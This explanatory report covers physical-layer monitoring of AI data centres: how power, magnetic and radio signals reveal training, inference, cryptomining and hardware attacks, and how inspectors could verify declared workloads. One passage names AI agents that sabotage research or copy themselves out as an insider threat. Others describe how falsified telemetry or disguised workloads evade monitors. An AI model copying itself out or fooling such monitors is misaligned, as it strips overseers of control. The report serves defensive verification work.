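# Physical-layer monitoring of AI data centres and the cooperation between industry and government that it needs

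## What physical-layer monitoring is and what it is meant to protect

Physical-layer monitoring means measuring the physical effects of computing equipment, such as the current it draws or the magnetic field around its cables, to infer what the equipment is doing. A busy chip draws more current and gives off more heat than an idle one, and the pattern of these changes over time depends on the program. Such an effect is called a side channel when it unintentionally carries information about the computation. Spies have long used side channels to steal secrets, but in physical-layer monitoring a defender or an inspector uses them to check machines whose software somebody may have tampered with.

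*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes AI data centres as purpose-built for training and running AI models. Accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, do most of the computing. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Fast networks connect the accelerators within a rack, and the racks to one another, so that thousands of chips can work on a single job.

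The company that runs this equipment is the operator. It may rent computing capacity to customers, who are called tenants. In colocation, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own servers.

### From the grid to the chip

A traditional data centre consumes 10 to 50 megawatts. *The Anatomy of AI Power*, a forum post, puts the newest AI clusters at around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. All of that power arrives at high voltage and must leave the last converter at about one volt.

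Power comes in from the grid through an on-site substation, which lowers the voltage, and through switchgear, the heavy switches and breakers that can isolate parts of the site. Voltages vary by site. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in training clusters, starts from a 13.8-kilovolt utility feed, while *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes a transformer that lowers 35 kilovolts to 415 or 480 volts.

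The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) comes next. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back to alternating current. If the grid fails, the battery in a conventional data centre has to carry the load for only a few seconds, until generators take over.

Power distribution units then divide the supply among rows and racks. A rack of ordinary processors peaks at around 30 kilowatts, according to *EasyRider*, and a rack of modern accelerators draws more than 100. Inside the rack, a power supply unit turns alternating current into direct current at about 48 volts. Voltage regulator modules on the circuit board, right beside the GPU, make the final step down to about one volt. At that voltage, a chip consuming several hundred watts needs several hundred amperes.

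Some power is lost at each conversion between the UPS and the chip. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, gives losses of 2 to 4 per cent in the UPS, 4 to 6 per cent in the rack's power supply and 8 to 12 per cent in the voltage regulators. Together, these losses mean that roughly 79 to 87 of every 100 watts entering the UPS reach the chip.

A sensor can sit almost anywhere along this path, and its position determines what it can measure. A probe on one GPU's supply cable measures the power drawn by that chip alone. A meter at the site's grid connection measures the combined draw of all the chips and the cooling, after batteries and other storage have smoothed some of the fluctuations.

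### Training and inference

An AI model consists largely of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. There are often many billions of them, and training uses data to adjust them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model produces an output. In the backward pass, the system calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and in the optimizer update it changes the parameters accordingly. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and needs only the forward pass.

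Training and inference draw power differently. Training keeps average consumption high, with abrupt swings across the whole facility when the system pauses to save a copy of its progress (*Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers*, 2026). Consumption during inference rises and falls with the number and length of users' requests. Any job the machines run is a workload, whether it is training, inference or something unrelated to AI, such as cryptocurrency mining. Physical-layer monitoring rests on the hope that different workloads leave traces distinct enough to tell them apart.

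### What could go wrong, and who might cause it

Security planners discuss theft of a model's parameters, or weights, more than any other loss. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explains that the weights embody all the data, research and computing that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that work and expense and needs only the model's architecture and enough hardware to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The files run to terabytes, which makes them hard to move out unnoticed. A power sensor probably guards against copying only indirectly, by revealing unfamiliar programs that an intruder runs along the way.

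An adversary can sabotage a data centre without stealing anything. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, warns that adversaries could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. A data centre's operational technology, the systems that control power, cooling and other physical equipment, is also vulnerable. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that an attacker who compromised these systems could in effect shut down all the computers.

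Physical attacks can also cause outages. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Probes that measure electrical current don't help against drones, but they may help somewhat when the harm comes through the computers themselves. *Bit2Watt* (2026), for example, treats GPU workloads as a possible means of attacking power infrastructure.

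Stolen computing time is a lesser problem, in which someone uses chips that another party pays for, for example to mine cryptocurrency. Undeclared use means running something other than what the operator or tenant says is running, and here the operator itself may be responsible. If a company has promised a regulator to run only inference at a site but trains a new model there, it hasn't stolen anything or broken into any system, and its own security team has no reason to raise an alarm.

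The possible attackers include foreign states, insiders and tenants. Foreign states have the most resources, and IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report which found that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies are secure enough to stop such attackers from taking model weights. Insiders already have access, and the 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they are a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else. Tenants are partly insiders, since they have legitimate access to some of the machines and may share a wall with a competitor.

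The newest suspected threat is the AI system itself. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, may act outside its authorisation because an attacker has manipulated it or because its training went wrong. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems "a distinct form of insider threat", but its first draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

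The "SL5" in that title refers to the highest of RAND's five security levels, which grade a system by the strongest attacker it can plausibly stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, Level 2 opportunistic professionals, Level 3 crime syndicates and insiders, Level 4 most standard operations by the leading state groups, and Level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in mid-2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

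IAPS argues that companies are likely to underinvest in security on their own because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, some of which falls on competitors and national security.

### Why a separate sensor

Operators already watch their machines closely. A GPU reports its own power, temperature and clock speed through software, and Nvidia's management library, for example, does this tens of times a second. This on-chip telemetry costs almost nothing and covers more quantities than a probe on a cable can, so it is the better tool for everyday faults.

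An attacker who controls a server also controls the programs on it that read the telemetry, write the log and send it to the security team. Gargiulo and Kulp describe how the attacker could report values that nobody measured, or replay a recording of an authorised job while a hidden one runs. Better analysis does not help, because the data are already false when the analysis begins. Trail of Bits concludes more generally in *Published Research* that security software remains vulnerable as long as it runs on the same computing unit as the rest of a compromised device's software. From Level 4 upwards, RAND calls for hardware protection for monitoring logs and, at the most critical points, no longer accepts assurances that rest on software alone.

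An off-chip sensor is a separate instrument, such as a current probe or a power meter, whose readings do not pass through the monitored chip. An intruder with complete control of the server can delete every log on it but cannot edit the sensor's readings from there. To avoid detection, the intruder has to either change the computation so that it draws power in a less suspicious way, or attack the sensor, its wiring or the computer that collects its readings. Disguising the computation tends to slow it substantially. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent.

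A separate sensor is harder to deceive, but it can still be deceived, and it loses much of its advantage if its readings travel over a network the intruder already controls. The data is also limited. A trace of electrical current contains no user names or file names, and it cannot by itself distinguish a thief from an engineer who forgot to register a job.

### One meter, two kinds of trust

In operator-run monitoring, the operator is the defender and looks for intruders, rogue insiders or misbehaving tenants. Suppose a cloud company fits current sensors to its racks. The job schedule and the servers' logs show that one rack is idle, but its sensor shows it drawing close to full power. The security team inspects the rack, finds a cryptocurrency miner and removes it. The team trusts the sensor because the company installed it, and it can also trust the job schedule.

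Suppose that an agreement between governments bars large training runs at a certain site, and the operator declares that the machines there only answer users' requests. The operator can choose what its logs report, but an inspector who owns a sensor on the supply cable can compare the sensor's readings with the declaration. This is outside verification, in which an independent party checks the operator without trusting its reports. Gargiulo and Kulp built a small version by clamping a probe around the supply conductors of a single Nvidia H200 GPU. They assumed that the operator was hostile and had full control of the chip.

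The same meter would work for both the cloud company and the inspector, but the inspector's job is much harder. The cloud company can check a strange reading against its own records, question the customer and open the server. The inspector faces an opponent who knows the sensor is there, chooses the workload, owns the building and has months to prepare. A detector that catches a careless miner may therefore fail against a determined operator, and test results from one situation do not apply to the other without further evidence.

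Gargiulo and Kulp write that an observer can read the physical channel without the operator's cooperation, but they also note that an auditor's probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. An inspector therefore does not have to rely on the operator's honesty, but someone must still grant access to the site.

### From eavesdropping to defence

The discovery underlying physical-layer monitoring was made by accident in 1943. A researcher at Bell Telephone was testing a machine that encrypted military teletype messages when he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine advanced a step. He could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. This account comes from *TEMPEST*, a once-secret article in the US National Security Agency's in-house journal. A news story copied to the Information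 Security News mailing list dates the article to 1972.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from the Corps' own cipher centre in New York and recorded signals for an hour. Within three or four hours they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text. Bell proposed shielding, filtering and masking the signals, but the Corps found a shielded machine too cumbersome and instead told commanders to control the ground around their equipment. After the war people forgot the problem until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when it read plain text from a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

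Further tests showed that every cipher machine leaked information. One finding is close to the subject of this report. In machines with rotating wheels, the voltage on the power line fluctuated with the number of wheels moving, so anyone who could measure the supply could learn something about the computation. TEMPEST became the cover name for the whole problem, and the name still appears in RAND's security levels, where side channels are a threat to block.

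In 2015, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security, which aimed to use the leak for defence. DARPA's reasoning matched the case against software logs. Defense One's *Pentagon takes an analog approach to securing the Internet of Things* (2015) reported that the agency wanted monitors that operate separately from the device they watch. Angelos Keromytis, who ran the programme, explained that malware cannot "directly reach through air and affect the monitoring device", according to a Bloomberg passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016). The same passage put the budget at $36 million.

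According to DARPA's programme page, *LADS* aimed to use a device's electromagnetic emissions, sound, power fluctuations or heat to confirm which software it was running, down to the function or even the single instruction. The programme, which has since ended, concentrated on small embedded devices, such as door controllers in secure buildings, which repeat a short program on one modest processor. An AI data centre runs changing workloads on thousands of powerful chips that share their power supplies, so success on a door controller would be weak evidence that the method works on a rack of GPUs.

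## How computation shows up in the power supply

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch moves a small electric charge that the power supply has to replace, so a chip draws more current when it switches more transistors per second. This is why measuring the current in a power cable can reveal something about the workload. Current is only a rough guide to how much arithmetic the chip is doing, because the same amount of arithmetic can use very different amounts of energy.

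### From arithmetic to watts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t)

F(t) is the number of arithmetic operations per second at time t, and r(t) is the energy each operation uses. P₀(t) is the overhead, the power used for everything other than computing, such as current leaking through idle transistors, cooling, and moving data in and out. If each operation uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), a chip doing 100 trillion operations a second draws 100 watts on top of its overhead. If each operation uses two picojoules, the same 100 watts supports only 50 trillion operations a second.

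The equation comes from a standard rule for digital chips, that switching power is αCV²f, where f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance of the circuitry (how much charge it holds per volt), and α is the share of that circuitry that switches in one tick of the clock. A chip that completes N operations per tick performs F = Nf operations a second. Replacing f with F/N gives a switching power of α(C/N)V² × F, so r = α(C/N)V². Clock frequency does not appear in r, so a faster clock increases the energy per operation only indirectly, because it usually needs a higher voltage.

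Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies by multiplying matrices on an Nvidia A100 GPU in 60 combinations of number format, input values and data location. The number format mattered most. Operations on 32-bit numbers engage more circuitry than those on 8-bit integers and used 13.5 times as much energy each. The input values changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88, since multiplying zeros flips few transistors. Fetching the data from farther away added only 4 per cent, although the researchers expect a much larger effect in jobs that mostly move data. They could not vary the voltage because the computing centre did not let them set the clock. Instead, they assumed a factor of about 1.5, because voltage moves by roughly 10 per cent either way and the energy rises with its square.

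The most efficient case used 0.786 picojoules per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, so the same amount of energy can do about 25 times as much arithmetic in one case as in the other. These figures count a share of the chip's idle power towards each operation, which makes slow formats look somewhat less efficient than they are. Idle power varied from 63 watts on a cold card to 96 watts just after a heavy job.

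Wattage is a poor measure of the number of operations because power use also depends on the number format and the data, which the operator chooses and a meter on the cable doesn't show. The rise and fall of the current over time is better evidence of what kind of program is running.

### A training step in the current

A GPU runs a large program as a sequence of kernels, small programs that each do one task, such as multiplying two matrices. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernels in machine-learning workloads last from a few hundred microseconds to a few milliseconds. One kernel may do intense arithmetic and the next mostly move data, so the current drawn by the GPU has a fast ripple.

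The training step produces a slower pattern beneath the ripple. In the forward pass, the GPU works through the model's layers, mostly multiplying large matrices, and the current stays high. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, and the current looks much the same. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200 GPU and found that the signal stayed relatively flat through both passes once they averaged out the ripple.

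Next, in the optimizer update, the GPU reads the parameters from memory, changes them slightly and writes them back, with little arithmetic in between. Memory probably limits the speed of this step while much of the arithmetic circuitry sits idle, and the signal dips briefly but deeply. Inference has no such update, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this phase distinguishes training more clearly than any other phase does.

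Large training runs add another dip in power. Each GPU has processed different data, so before the update the GPUs must combine the corrections they calculated in the backward pass. They exchange these over the network, and the faster GPUs wait for the slowest. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes the resulting power draw as a square wave, in which the GPUs run near their rated power during the computation and fall almost to idle during the exchange.

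Sources disagree on how far the power falls. *EasyRider* says that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load within a fraction of a second. The model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) has a smaller drop, averaging about 30 per cent of peak power, and computation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. Differences in software may explain part of the gap. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) traces the swings at a Meta data centre to periods when the GPUs communicate without computing. A program that sends some corrections while it calculates others should therefore cause a smaller drop.

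Training runs also contain longer interruptions. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded jobs on up to 16 servers with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B (trained the finished model further on new data), power took about three minutes to ramp up while the software loaded the model and prepared the data. When they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 16 servers, power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The swings were largest when the program paused training to generate test images, a form of inference. Some of the most conspicuous features of a training run's power use may therefore come from setup or inference rather than training itself.

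### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

Inference on a language model has two phases. The model first processes all of the prompt's tokens together, which makes heavy use of the GPU's arithmetic circuits. It then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it does comparatively little arithmetic with them.

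Jain and colleagues measured the power draw of an AMD MI300X, a GPU rated at 750 watts, while it ran the language model Qwen3-14B. Power was close to the rating during prompt reading and below it during token generation. Readings averaged over 50 milliseconds looked steady, but readings at one-millisecond intervals repeatedly jumped above the rating, mostly during prompt reading. After each jump the chip corrected its clock frequency, so the same kernel ran at varying speeds. A detector therefore has to tolerate differences between the power traces of identical jobs.

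A commercial service processes requests from many users together in a batch. New requests join the batch and finished ones leave it at every step, so the work has no fixed rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the inference load as irregular token generation with short bursts of prompt reading at random times.

High and nearly constant power draw does not prove that a server is training a model, because a busy inference server can show the same pattern. Vercellino and colleagues sent a steady stream of prompts to Llama-3 70B on one four-GPU server. At 25 prompts a second, the server's consumption levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts, apart from some sudden drops. Its processors and GPUs have a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts.

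### Why the sampling rate matters

A digital sensor's sampling rate is the number of readings it takes per second. The sensor needs more than two readings per cycle to follow an oscillation, so it can follow only frequencies below half its sampling rate. Engineers call this upper limit the Nyquist limit.

Suppose a GPU repeats a pattern of work every half millisecond, so that its current oscillates 2,000 times a second, or at 2 kilohertz. A sensor that samples at 10 kilohertz takes five readings per cycle and shows the oscillation clearly, because 2 kilohertz is well below the sensor's Nyquist limit of 5 kilohertz. A meter that samples at 20 hertz takes readings 50 milliseconds apart, which is exactly 100 cycles, so it always measures the current at the same point in the cycle and shows a flat line.

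A slow meter can also show a false signal, which can be worse than a flat line. If the GPU speeds up slightly, to 2,003 hertz, each reading by the 20-hertz meter falls a little later in the current's cycle. The readings then show a 3-hertz oscillation that doesn't exist. This error is called aliasing, and it can't be detected from the readings alone.

Many meters average the power between readings, which suppresses most false oscillations but can also erase real ones. According to Kimpson and colleagues, averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of an oscillation of frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. For a training cycle that repeats once a second, a 0.1-second window preserves 98 per cent of the swing and a half-second window preserves 64 per cent. A one-second window removes the swing completely, because each reading then averages the high and low phases of one whole cycle.

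### Four places to measure

| Measuring point | Sampling rate | What it shows | What it loses | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip telemetry | Tens to about 1,000 readings a second | Power of each GPU; starts, stops and slower phases of a job | Most individual kernels | The operator, through software |
| Coil on one GPU's supply cable | 10 million a second | Ripple from kernels; phases of a training step | The steady level of power; all other GPUs | The owner of the probe |
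| Meter in the rack's power supplies | Updated ten times a second, averaged over one second, logged every few seconds | Total load of the rack | Individual GPUs; cycles of about a second | The operator, unless an inspector installs a separate meter |
| Meter for the whole facility | 20 a second in simulations | The shared rhythm of a large training job | Individual racks; most small jobs; anything above 10 hertz | The owner of the meter, though the operator controls everything behind it |

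**On the chip.** Vercellino and colleagues read Nvidia's telemetry every tenth of a second, with an error of about 5 per cent. By the Nyquist rule, readings at that rate can capture changes up to 5 hertz, which is enough for most training steps but far too slow for kernels. Jain and colleagues used AMD's counters, which report an average for every millisecond and so hide shorter peaks. Both kinds of reading reach the user through software, so an intruder or a dishonest operator can falsify them.

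Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable without cutting it. Only a changing current induces a voltage in the loop, so the coil can't measure how many watts the GPU is drawing. Their coil was limited to oscillations between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz.

Such an instrument can show a training step that lasts a second, even though the step seems too slow for it, because the fast ripple grows and shrinks as the GPU moves from one phase to the next. Gargiulo and Kulp calculated the signal's strength over two-millisecond intervals and looked for repetition in the result.

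Almost all of the signal the researchers recorded from AI workloads lay below 20 kilohertz. Higher frequencies accounted for 1.5 per cent of the power during the optimizer update and less than half a per cent in the other phases. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz. When the researchers cut the sampling rate to about 38 kilohertz, which puts the Nyquist limit at 19 kilohertz, their classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. A much cheaper instrument than theirs may therefore be enough for an inspector. However, the evidence comes from one GPU model, and the inference recordings cover only prompt processing, not token generation.

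Ardestani and colleagues describe the meters at a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. A small circuit in each rack's power supply measures voltage and current and reports a result every 100 milliseconds. A second chip averages these results over one second, which would by itself remove a one-second training cycle from the data. The monitoring system then logs the average every few seconds.

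The readings were also consistently too high. The engineers discovered this by connecting an oscilloscope to a rack's input and checking sensors on the panels that feed groups of racks. They now take the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which matches the panel sensors more closely. This is good enough for managing power, which is the purpose of these meters, but it discards nearly all the information needed to detect workloads. Measuring at the rack can still be useful with a faster meter.

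The power equipment between a GPU and the facility's meter can smooth out fast changes in power draw, even before an operator adds batteries or software for that purpose. Adding up thousands of chips removes more detail. If 10,000 GPUs each fluctuate by 100 watts in step, the building's load moves by a megawatt, but if they fluctuate independently, it moves by only about 10 kilowatts. This is because independent fluctuations mostly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of GPUs.

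Training falls between these two cases. Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks on different GPUs were milliseconds apart even when the GPUs worked on the same synchronised job. In the building's total power draw, a mismatch of a few milliseconds largely smooths out the ripple from kernels but hardly affects a cycle that lasts a second.

The shape and period of the cycle depend on the job. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes regular dips during synchronisation, bursts of computing with short idle gaps, and a sustained square wave. Kimpson and colleagues simulate training cycles at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz, or roughly one per second. Production measurements on H100 clusters, cited in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, show periods from one second to tens of seconds. A detector that searches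 only around one hertz could miss the slower jobs.

Much of the case for the building meter still rests on modelling. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many GPUs, and they say that any claim about what reaches an external sensor is a prediction until someone measures at the chip and the meter at the same time.

### Magnetic fields, radio, sound and heat

Power is the best-studied signal for this purpose. Kimpson and colleagues chose it because every operation uses energy. They suggest that an inspector could also place an antenna, a microphone or a thermal camera beside a rack, but they tested none of these. The discussion of sound and heat below is based on general physics rather than on trials in AI data centres.

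Every current creates a magnetic field, which is what the Rogowski coil relies on. A small magnetic sensor close to a circuit board can pick out the current in one part of the board, which a cable probe can't do. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Maia and others that used a GPU's magnetic field to work out the architecture of the model it was running. But the field weakens quickly with distance, and the fields of neighbouring cables overlap, so each sensor covers only a small area.

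Rapidly changing currents also emit radio waves, which travel farther. Gargiulo and Kulp cite 2026 work in which Xiao and others inferred model architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at long range. Radio can also carry high frequencies that filters in the power supply remove from the cable. The long range can help a defender, but it also means that an antenna in a hall full of GPUs receives emissions from all of them at once.

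Coils and capacitors emit sound because they vibrate slightly as the current through them changes. Ordinary microphones respond to frequencies up to about 20 kilohertz, roughly the range in which Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the electrical signal. A microphone needs no access to the wiring, but it has to pick out these faint sounds from the loud noise of the cooling fans. The fan noise mainly indicates how hot the equipment is.

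Heat is the slowest signal because metal and coolant take seconds or minutes to warm up. This delay blurs individual training steps, although a thermal camera can still show which servers are busy. Heat is more useful as a check on the electricity meter, because nearly all the power that enters a rack leaves it as heat. A rack that consumes 100 kilowatts will warm a flow of 2.4 litres of water per second by about 10 degrees Celsius. If the coolant carries away 100 kilowatts while the meter shows 60, either an instrument is wrong or the rack has a supply that bypasses the meter.

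## Detecting intruders, altered hardware and harmful electrical loads

Some detectors for operator-run monitoring are trained on labelled recordings of both attacks and ordinary work, and may miss an attack that nobody has recorded. Others perform a signature check, which means they are trained only on the signal of declared work and flag anything that departs from it. A signature check can catch new attacks, but it may also raise an alarm when a customer starts a new, legitimate program.

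Researchers judge a detector by its detection rate (the share of attacks it flags) and its false-alarm rate (how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong). Both depend heavily on the equipment, and most tests in this field used desktop graphics cards, small processor boards or programmable test chips. Supply-current measurements from a recent server GPU do exist, for example in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), but that paper used a single Nvidia H200 NVL and tested an operator's declarations rather than looking for intruders.

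### Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining

A cryptocurrency miner computes the same kind of function millions of times a second on slightly different inputs to find a winning output. This repetition makes mining a good target for physical detection.

In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) detected cryptocurrency mining from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables. They attached a three-dollar magnetic sensor to the side of a desktop computer, read it 38,400 times a second and analysed the readings on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. The whole prototype cost about $40 and had no network connection.

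Mining alternates between calculation and memory access. One common algorithm, Ethash, does arithmetic, looks up 64 random entries in memory and then does more arithmetic. When the researchers removed either the arithmetic or the lookups, the magnetic signature disappeared. This suggests that a program has to combine the two to produce the signature, and heavy or repetitive calculation alone isn't enough.

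The frequency of the signature is predictable. A GPU computes hashes (the outputs of the function) in large batches, and its magnetic field peaks once per batch, so

f = H / n

where f is the mining frequency, H is the number of hashes per second and n is the number in each batch. The GTX 1080 Ti, an older Nvidia card, has 28 processing units. Each has 65,535 registers, which are small storage slots, and computing one hash takes about 80 of them. The card also groups its work in units of 32, so each processing unit can handle 800 hashes at a time and the whole card 22,400. At 33 million hashes a second, that gives about 1,473 batches a second, or 1,473 hertz.

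The defender knows the card but not the mining program, so MagTracer searches a range of frequencies, from 827 to 1,628 hertz for this card. Tailoring the range to each card, instead of using one wide range for all cards, raised the average detection rate from 90 to 98.6 per cent and cut the false-alarm rate from 2.42 to 0.31 per cent.

About once a second, MagTracer classifies the signal as mining or ordinary work. It cuts the signal into 75 short segments and finds the most prominent frequency in each. The classifier's inputs are how many segments have their peak in the mining range, how far these peaks stand out and how similar the segments are to one another. The researchers trained it on labelled recordings of both kinds of activity.

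The tests of the detector covered 14 graphics cards, 12 from Nvidia and two from AMD, with nearly 19,000 recordings of mining and almost 58,000 of ordinary tasks, including AI training. The false-alarm rate did not exceed 0.69 per cent on any card. Of the 80 ordinary tasks, 36 kept the GPU more than 99 per cent busy, so the detector was not simply reacting to a heavy load. At one decision a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.31 per cent would produce about 11 false alarms an hour on a computer that is not mining. An operator would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and wait for several in a row.

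When Xiao and colleagues trained the classifier on one card and tested it on the other 13, the average detection rate fell to 83.3 per cent, and on the worst card it was 49 per cent. The detection rate also fell below 50 per cent when the miner shared the GPU with demanding games or graphics programs, and to 70.6 per cent when two mining algorithms ran at once. Pausing the miner was a less effective way to evade detection. The rate stayed above 81 per cent as long as the miner was idle for less than 77 per cent of the time, and a miner that is idle for longer earns little.

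The test most like a data centre took place in a small room with more than 30 servers, where the detector caught 97.4 per cent of mining and raised no false alarms, which shows that it can work despite background noise from other machines. However, the researchers did not test it on a server with several GPUs. The sensor works up to 24 centimetres away through a metal panel, so they expect one in the middle of a 48-centimetre-wide server to cover all the GPUs inside. Nobody has shown that a three-dollar sensor can detect mining on one of eight GPUs amid the magnetic fields of the other seven, which might all be training a model.

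Later work moved towards signature checks. In *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that mining programs change too often for a detector to rely on recorded examples. Their system, MagInspector, learns only the magnetic signals of legitimate programs. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild signals. The network typically rebuilds unfamiliar signals less accurately than familiar ones, so a poor reconstruction is suspicious. On four generations of Nvidia GPUs and two of AMD, Cao and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 25.5 and 17.8 per cent when the mining signal varied.

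*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) found only two earlier papers on detecting GPU mining, MagTracer and a study by Pott and others. Pott's team showed that a CPU's built-in event counters could reveal mining on the CPU with 96 per cent accuracy but were not sufficient to detect mining on a GPU. They therefore trained classifiers on the GPU's own readings, such as fan speed, temperature and power use.

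Those readings are on-chip telemetry, as are the most relevant recent measurements from a server GPU. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded 20 quantities ten times a second on an Nvidia L40S while it was idle, did ordinary AI work or ran simulated attacks. In one recording, the GPU drew high power and ran at maximum clock speeds while reporting zero utilisation, which no legitimate job in the study did. A wattmeter would have shown only that the GPU was busy. To spot the contradiction, a detector also needs the utilisation reading, which comes from the chip and which an intruder could therefore falsify.

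### Attacks on the processor and its memory

Some attacks exploit the way a processor or memory chip works and leave the installed software unchanged. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that it disturbs the electric charge in a neighbouring row and flips bits there. If the right bit flips, the attacker may gain full control of the computer. Spectre attacks cause a processor to read a secret while it runs instructions that it predicts a program will need, and then recover the secret from small differences in memory access times. In a covert channel, two programs exchange bits by keeping a shared component busy or leaving it idle, even though they are not supposed to communicate.

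Wei, Aysu and colleagues tried to detect all three from power consumption in *Using Power-Anomalies to Counter Evasive Micro-Architectural Attacks in Embedded Systems*, presented in 2019 at HOST, a hardware-security conference. They tested on an Odroid-XU3, a small board with a processor like those in phones and a built-in power monitor that took a reading every five milliseconds.

The detectors were trained only on recordings of legitimate programs, which were face detection, video encoding, cryptographic hashing and a robot's navigation software. Each decision used half a second of data. A simple method that compared new recordings with the nearest known ones failed. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal behaviour, and a small neural network for data that change over time both worked well. With face detection as the normal program, both caught 99 per cent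 of each kind of attack, with false-alarm rates below 1 per cent.

At two decisions a second, even that could mean dozens of false alarms an hour. Wei and colleagues want their detector to pass its alerts to a second system that compares them with evidence from other detectors and devices.

They also considered an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to imitate the power consumption of a legitimate program, which takes time and so slows the attack. The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate recording. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

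| Attack | Speed without disguise | Speed with the strongest disguise | Scores against that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel through the processor's cache | 7,574 bits a second | 209 bits a second | 0.59 (neural network), 0.69 (support vector machine) |
| Spectre | 7.1 bits a second | 1 bit a second | 0.91 (neural network), 0.87 (support vector machine) |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits | Fails | None, since the attack no longer works |

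A Rowhammer attack can't evade detection because it needs an uninterrupted burst of memory access lasting about 64 milliseconds, much longer than the five milliseconds between power readings. If the attacker spreads the accesses out, no bits flip. Slowing Spectre to a seventh of its normal speed conceals it only partly. The detectors fail against the covert channel once it runs 36 times more slowly than normal, with the neural network doing little better than chance. At that speed, 209 bits a second, a program can still leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over a second. The detector would therefore seriously hinder someone moving large amounts of data through the cache, but not someone who wants only a key.

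This evidence comes from one small board running four legitimate programs, whereas a GPU server runs far more varied work at hundreds of times the power. However, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer attacks also work on GPUs with GDDR memory, which is used in graphics cards and some server GPUs. The largest AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory instead.

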